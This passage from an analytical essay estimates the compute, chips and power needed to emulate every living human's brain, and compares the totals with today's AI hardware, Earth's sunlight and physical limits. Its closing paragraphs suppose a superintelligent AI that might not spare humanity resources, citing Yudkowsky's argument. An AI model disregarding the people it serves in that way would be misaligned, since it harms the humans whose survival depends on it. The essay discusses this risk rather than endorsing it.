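| 5, electrical detail | 38% | 8.3 × 10^31 |
| 6, metabolites | 24% | 8.3 × 10^34 |
| 7, proteins | 6% | 8.3 × 10^35 |
| 8 or finer | 0.6% | 8.3 × 10^36 or more |

The median is 8.3 × 10^31 FLOP/s, and there is an 87% chance that the total lies between 8.3 × 10^28 and 8.3 × 10^34. The average is not a useful summary here because level 10, despite a probability of about 1 in 300,000, requires so much compute that it raises the average to 2.8 × 10^47, far above any total that is likely under the distribution.

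The result is sensitive to these guesses. Centring the distribution on level 4 or level 6 shifts the median by three orders of magnitude. Doubling the standard deviation to two levels cuts the probability of levels 4 to 6 from 87% to 55%.

Carlsmith's estimates are much lower. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s per brain is probably enough and 10^21 very probably enough, or 8.3 × 10^24 and 8.3 × 10^30 FLOP/s for everyone. The distribution based on the workshop gives a 69% chance of needing at least 10^22 FLOP/s per brain. Part of the gap arises because Carlsmith asked how much compute would match the brain's performance, not how much would emulate it. He also warns that the more than 30 experts he consulted were not representative and may have leaned towards low requirements.

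Neither set of probabilities is based on an experiment that compared levels of detail in a working brain emulation. Sandberg calls his inputs "the author's own guesses", and the one for the level of detail goes back to a two-day meeting in 2007. A new poll with different participants could move the median by several orders of magnitude without any new measurements.

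## The totals against existing computers, power and physical limits

All the AI chips in the world could run perhaps one or two thousand five-compartment emulations at once. Running one for every living person would take about 1.7 × 10^14 Nvidia H100 chips, about four million times the present stock, and more power than all the sunlight that reaches Earth. With much better hardware, even emulations with full electrical detail could run within a planet's energy supply. Tracking every molecule in femtosecond steps would take more power than the Sun puts out, even if each operation used only the thermodynamic minimum for erasing one bit.

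### The world's stock of AI chips

The research group Epoch AI measures the world's AI hardware in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is 1.979 × 10^15 dense 8-bit operations per second, according to the group's *Methodology*. *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's speed at these operations by the H100's, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and about 16 million of them were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* (2026) gives a similar figure of 17.1 million for early 2026, citing a Stanford University report.

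The stock has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI tracks 99 large data centers whose computing equipment has a combined power capacity of 15.7 gigawatts. The five largest hold 4.85 million H100-equivalents and have 4.42 gigawatts of that capacity, or about 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. If the other sites have the same ratio, all 99 hold about 17 million. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Dividing 17 million by those shares gives a world stock of about 37 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 22 to 57 million.

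Sales figures give a somewhat higher number. The stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million were sold that year. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, 2026 would add 33 million and bring the total to 53 million, though some of those chips would not yet be installed. The comparisons below assume 40 million, which could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more. At 8-bit precision, 40 million H100-equivalents have a peak speed of 7.9 × 10^22 operations per second.

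The nodes that ran the brain simulation on LineShine, the fastest machine on the TOP500 list, have a peak speed of 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is only a sixth of the speed needed to emulate one brain in real time with five compartments per neuron and every synapse updated at every step.

### Why the headline speed does not apply

Most of an H100's advertised speed comes from circuits that multiply matrices (dense grids of numbers). Multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on 2n² inputs, or n operations per number loaded from memory. When n is 1,000, that is enough to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy. A brain model, however, uses each synapse's strength at most once per time step.

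Writing a brain's connections as one enormous matrix would make things worse. With 86 billion neurons, the grid would have 7.4 × 10^21 entries, and only 1.7 × 10^14 of them, about one in 44 million, would be actual synapses. The rest would be zeros, and the matrix circuits would multiply them anyway. At 10,000 steps per second, that takes:

**2 × 7.4 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP/s**

Updating every synapse directly takes ten million times less compute. The equations for ion channels don't suit these circuits either, because each compartment needs its own exponentials and divisions. Eight-bit numbers would also be far too coarse.

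An H100 reaches 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, about a thirtieth of its 8-bit matrix speed. If the whole stock were H100s, it would provide 2.7 × 10^21 usable FLOP/s. The true figure is probably lower, because chip designers have put most of their recent effort into matrix circuits. Nvidia's B200 counts as more than two H100-equivalents, but it is only 10% to 20% faster than an H100 on ordinary arithmetic.

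A cluster can have enough compute to emulate a brain by its matrix speed but not by its ordinary arithmetic speed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare their five-compartment scenario, which needs 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s per brain, with Colossus, a cluster built by Elon Musk's company xAI, at a peak of roughly 10^20 FLOP/s. The LessWrong post discussed earlier points out that this peak is the matrix speed, which would be enough for seven brains. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has about the same matrix speed, but its ordinary arithmetic speed is 6.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, enough for half a brain.

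Small trained networks that stand in for neurons might be an exception, since they consist largely of matrix multiplications. The chip could run them efficiently on its fast circuits if thousands of cells of the same type shared one set of weights and differed only in their inputs and stored state, but nobody has shown that cells can share weights this way.

### From thousands of emulations to billions

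The LessWrong post's central estimate is that one real-time emulation needs 20,000 H100-equivalents, a number set by memory rather than arithmetic. It uses the forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, that the world will have 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 100 million a year later. That would be enough for 2,000 emulations at the first date and 5,000 at the second, or 20 and 50 if only 1% of the hardware were available.

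The central figure depends on deleting weak synapses. Emulating a brain with all its synapses would take the 55,000 H100s calculated earlier, so the present stock could hold about 730 such brains. Both counts also assume that all the chips could work together, although they are spread across hundreds of data centers and belong to competing companies.

For everyone alive, the calculation is:

**8.3 × 10^9 people × 20,000 = 1.7 × 10^14 H100-equivalents**

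Emulating every living human in real time would take about 165 trillion chips, 4.2 million times the present stock. At the post's rental price of $2 per chip-hour, they would cost $330 trillion an hour, nearly three times what the world economy produces in a year.

The next table repeats the calculation for other models. Except in the second row, it counts only the chips needed for arithmetic, at 6.7 × 10^13 FLOP/s each.

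| Model | FLOP/s per person | H100s per person | H100s for everyone | Multiple of present stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point neurons without synapses | 10^15 | 15 | 1.2 × 10^11 | 3,100 |
| Five compartments, sized by memory | 3 × 10^17 to 10^18 | 20,000 | 1.7 × 10^14 | 4.2 million |
| Five compartments, every synapse updated | 1.4 × 10^19 | 209,000 | 1.7 × 10^15 | 43 million |
| Full electrical detail | 10^22 | 150 million | 1.2 × 10^18 | 31 billion |

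The first row understates the hardware needed, because a network of point neurons also has to store its synapses. Even one petabyte per brain, the bottom of the published range, fills the memory of 12,500 H100s. That raises the total for everyone to 10^14 chips, only 40% below the five-compartment figure. In the last row, emulating a single person would take almost four times as many chips as the world has.

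If the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would close even the four-million-fold gap in about 17 years, reaching 1.7 × 10^14 H100-equivalents. But the chips would also need electricity, and its supply has much firmer limits.

### Converting the totals to watts

An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts. Epoch AI notes that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networking and cooling need power too. At 1,400 watts per H100, each ordinary operation takes:

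**1,400 ÷ (6.7 × 10^13) = 2.1 × 10^-11 joules**

Data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5% of the world total, according to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*. The world total was therefore about 27,700 terawatt-hours, an average of 3.2 × 10^12 watts. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that AI computing used only tens of gigawatts in mid-2026. Sunlight delivers about 1.7 × 10^17 watts to Earth, and the Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts in total.

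| FLOP/s per person | Model | Power for everyone (watts) | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | Point neurons without synapses | 1.7 × 10^14 | 55 times world electricity use |
| 3.1 × 10^17 | Five compartments, event-driven synapses | 5.4 × 10^16 | A third of the sunlight reaching Earth |
| 1.4 × 10^19 | Five compartments, every synapse updated | 2.4 × 10^18 | 14 times that sunlight |
| 10^22 | Full electrical detail | 1.7 × 10^21 | 10,000 times that sunlight |
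| 10^25 | Metabolites | 1.7 × 10^24 | 0.5% of the Sun's output |
| 10^26 | Proteins | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5% of the Sun's output |
| 10^27 | Protein states | 1.7 × 10^26 | 46% of the Sun's output |
| 10^30 | Protein locations | 1.7 × 10^29 | 460 Suns |
| 10^43 | Single molecules | 1.7 × 10^42 | 4.6 × 10^15 Suns |

The world's 8.3 billion living human brains use about 1.7 × 10^11 watts in total, at 20 watts each. That is equal to 5% of the world's electricity use and a thousandth of the smallest figure in the table. The smallest figure is 21 kilowatts per person. Emulating one person in full electrical detail would take 210 gigawatts, more than all living human brains use together.

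These figures count only arithmetic and assume the chips are never idle. If memory sets the number of chips, each person needs 20,000 H100s, and the fleet for everyone would draw up to 2.3 × 10^17 watts, about 1.4 times the sunlight reaching Earth. The real draw would be lower, because idle arithmetic units use less power than busy ones. The large simulations of point neurons imply a peak of 3 × 10^19 to 9 × 10^19 FLOP/s per brain. With as much power per peak FLOP/s as the H100s, emulating everyone would take 30 to 90 times the sunlight reaching Earth.

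Chips designed for spiking networks need less power. Matching one brain's neuron count would take 43 of the Darwin Monkey computers described earlier, each of which uses roughly as much power as a household. Ostrovsky puts an average American household at 29 kilowatt-hours a day, or 1.2 kilowatts. At that rate, the machines would draw 52 kilowatts for one person and 4.3 × 10^14 watts for everyone. That is 0.25% of the sunlight reaching Earth, but well over a hundred times the world's electricity use.

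Heat would be a problem on Earth even if the energy came from another source, such as fusion. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back to space. Releasing another 2.3 × 10^17 watts would almost triple what it has to radiate. Radiated power grows with the fourth power of temperature, so the planet's effective temperature as seen from space would rise by a factor of 2.9^(1/4), from 255 kelvin (−18 °C) to about 333 kelvin (60 °C). The ground would be hotter still because the atmosphere traps heat. Most of the computers would therefore have to be in space.

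### How much better hardware could become

At 300 kelvin, near room temperature, Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. An H100 in a data center uses about seven billion times that much for each operation, but engineers could not eliminate all of the difference, because one 32-bit multiplication involves a thousand or more steps in which an ordinary circuit discards information. If each operation erases 1,000 bits, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^-18 joules per operation, and energy use could fall by a factor of about seven million at most.

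Dividing a power supply by the energy per operation, and then by 8.3 billion, gives the most detailed emulation it could support for everyone:

| Energy per operation | FLOP/s per person on all of Earth's sunlight | FLOP/s per person on the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| Present H100, 2.1 × 10^-11 joules | 9.8 × 10^17 | 2.2 × 10^27 |
| 1,000 bits erased, 2.9 × 10^-18 joules | 7.1 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^34 |
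| One bit erased, 2.9 × 10^-21 joules | 7.1 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^37 |

With present chips, Earth's sunlight could power emulations that use point neurons with merged synapses or the event-driven five-compartment model, but not ones that update every synapse at every step. If computers used only the minimum energy needed to erase bits, and erased 1,000 bits per operation, full electrical detail would take 0.14% of Earth's sunlight, while including metabolites would take 1.4 times all of it. Earth's sunlight could power the levels that include proteins and their states only if each operation erased one bit.

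A star could power the protein levels even with today's chips, if someone could build enough chips and collect all the star's light. Tracking where proteins sit inside the cell, at 10^30 FLOP/s per person, would need hardware about 500 times better, a modest improvement by these standards. Following each molecule as a random walk, at 10^34 FLOP/s per person, would just fit within the star's output at 1,000 bits per operation.

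The published estimate for simulating single molecules, 10^43 FLOP/s per brain, is outside the table's range. At one erased bit per operation, emulating everyone at this level would need the power output of about 630,000 Suns. Colder computers would need less power, because the minimum energy to erase a bit is proportional to temperature, but cooling from 300 to 3 kelvin reduces it only by a factor of 100.

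Reversible computers, which erase almost nothing, could in principle escape this limit, but another would still apply. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 elementary operations per second if all its mass-energy goes into computing. If one such operation counts as one FLOP, emulating everyone at the molecular level would take about 150 kilograms of matter. Lloyd's computer would be a ball of radiation at about a billion kelvin, and he offered it as a bound, not a design. The case against molecular emulation therefore applies only to computers that erase bits in the usual way, which include every computer now used for this kind of work.

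### Bostrom's planet-mass computer

*Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003) cites Robert Bradbury's rough estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second. That is 1.2 × 10^32 operations per second for each of 8.3 billion people. Emulating everyone in full electrical detail would use less than a ten-billionth of this capacity. Tracking protein locations would use 0.8% of it. Random-walk models of every molecule would need 83 such computers, and the femtosecond molecular model would need 83 billion.

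The sunlight reaching Earth could not power this machine, though a planet's mass might be enough to build it. That sunlight, 1.7 × 10^17 watts, would provide 1.7 × 10^-25 joules for each of 10^42 operations per second, 17,000 times less than the minimum energy needed to erase one bit at 300 kelvin. The Sun's whole output would provide 3.8 × 10^-16 joules per operation, which is well above that minimum but 55,000 times less than an H100 uses. The "planet" in Bostrom's figure therefore describes only the amount of material, and the machine would also need either a star's power or reversible computing.

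### The argument from a tiny share of resources

Bostrom used the planet-mass computer to argue that a technologically mature civilization would easily have enough computing power to simulate its ancestors. He assumed 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain and estimated 10^33 to 10^36 operations for the mental lives of all humans who have ever lived. One planet-mass computer could simulate them all by using less than a millionth of its processing power for one second.

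He multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds a year and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second. The product is 1.5 × 10^34 to 1.5 × 10^37 operations, roughly ten times his result. The upper end would take the computer 15 millionths of a second at full power, so the error hardly weakens the argument.

Bostrom's arithmetic for advanced civilizations would also apply to a powerful AI that kept humanity running as emulations. At 10^17 operations per second per person, emulating the present population would take less than a trillionth of one planet-mass computer's capacity. At 10^27, the level of protein states, it would still take less than a ten-thousandth. The argument fails only if an emulation has to track single molecules. The choice between point neurons and detailed electrical models therefore makes little difference to the argument, though it greatly changes the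 hardware needed in the near term.

It is less clear whether emulation would use less energy than leaving people alive on Earth, which receives only 4.5 × 10^-10 of the Sun's output. With present chips, emulating everyone would use less energy than that sunlight only below about 10^18 FLOP/s per person. With hardware that erased 1,000 bits per operation, the threshold would rise to 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s per person, and emulations in full electrical detail would use far less energy than the sunlight reaching Earth.

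An AI also wouldn't necessarily run the emulations just because they needed only a small share of its resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made this objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). He compared asking a superintelligence to spare Earth's sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, then worth about $170 billion, for $77. That is the same fraction of Arnault's wealth as Earth's sunlight is of the Sun's output, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. Yudkowsky was discussing people living on Earth, but his objection applies equally to emulations. An AI would have to care at least slightly about keeping them running, and estimates of FLOP/s per brain don't help predict whether it would.
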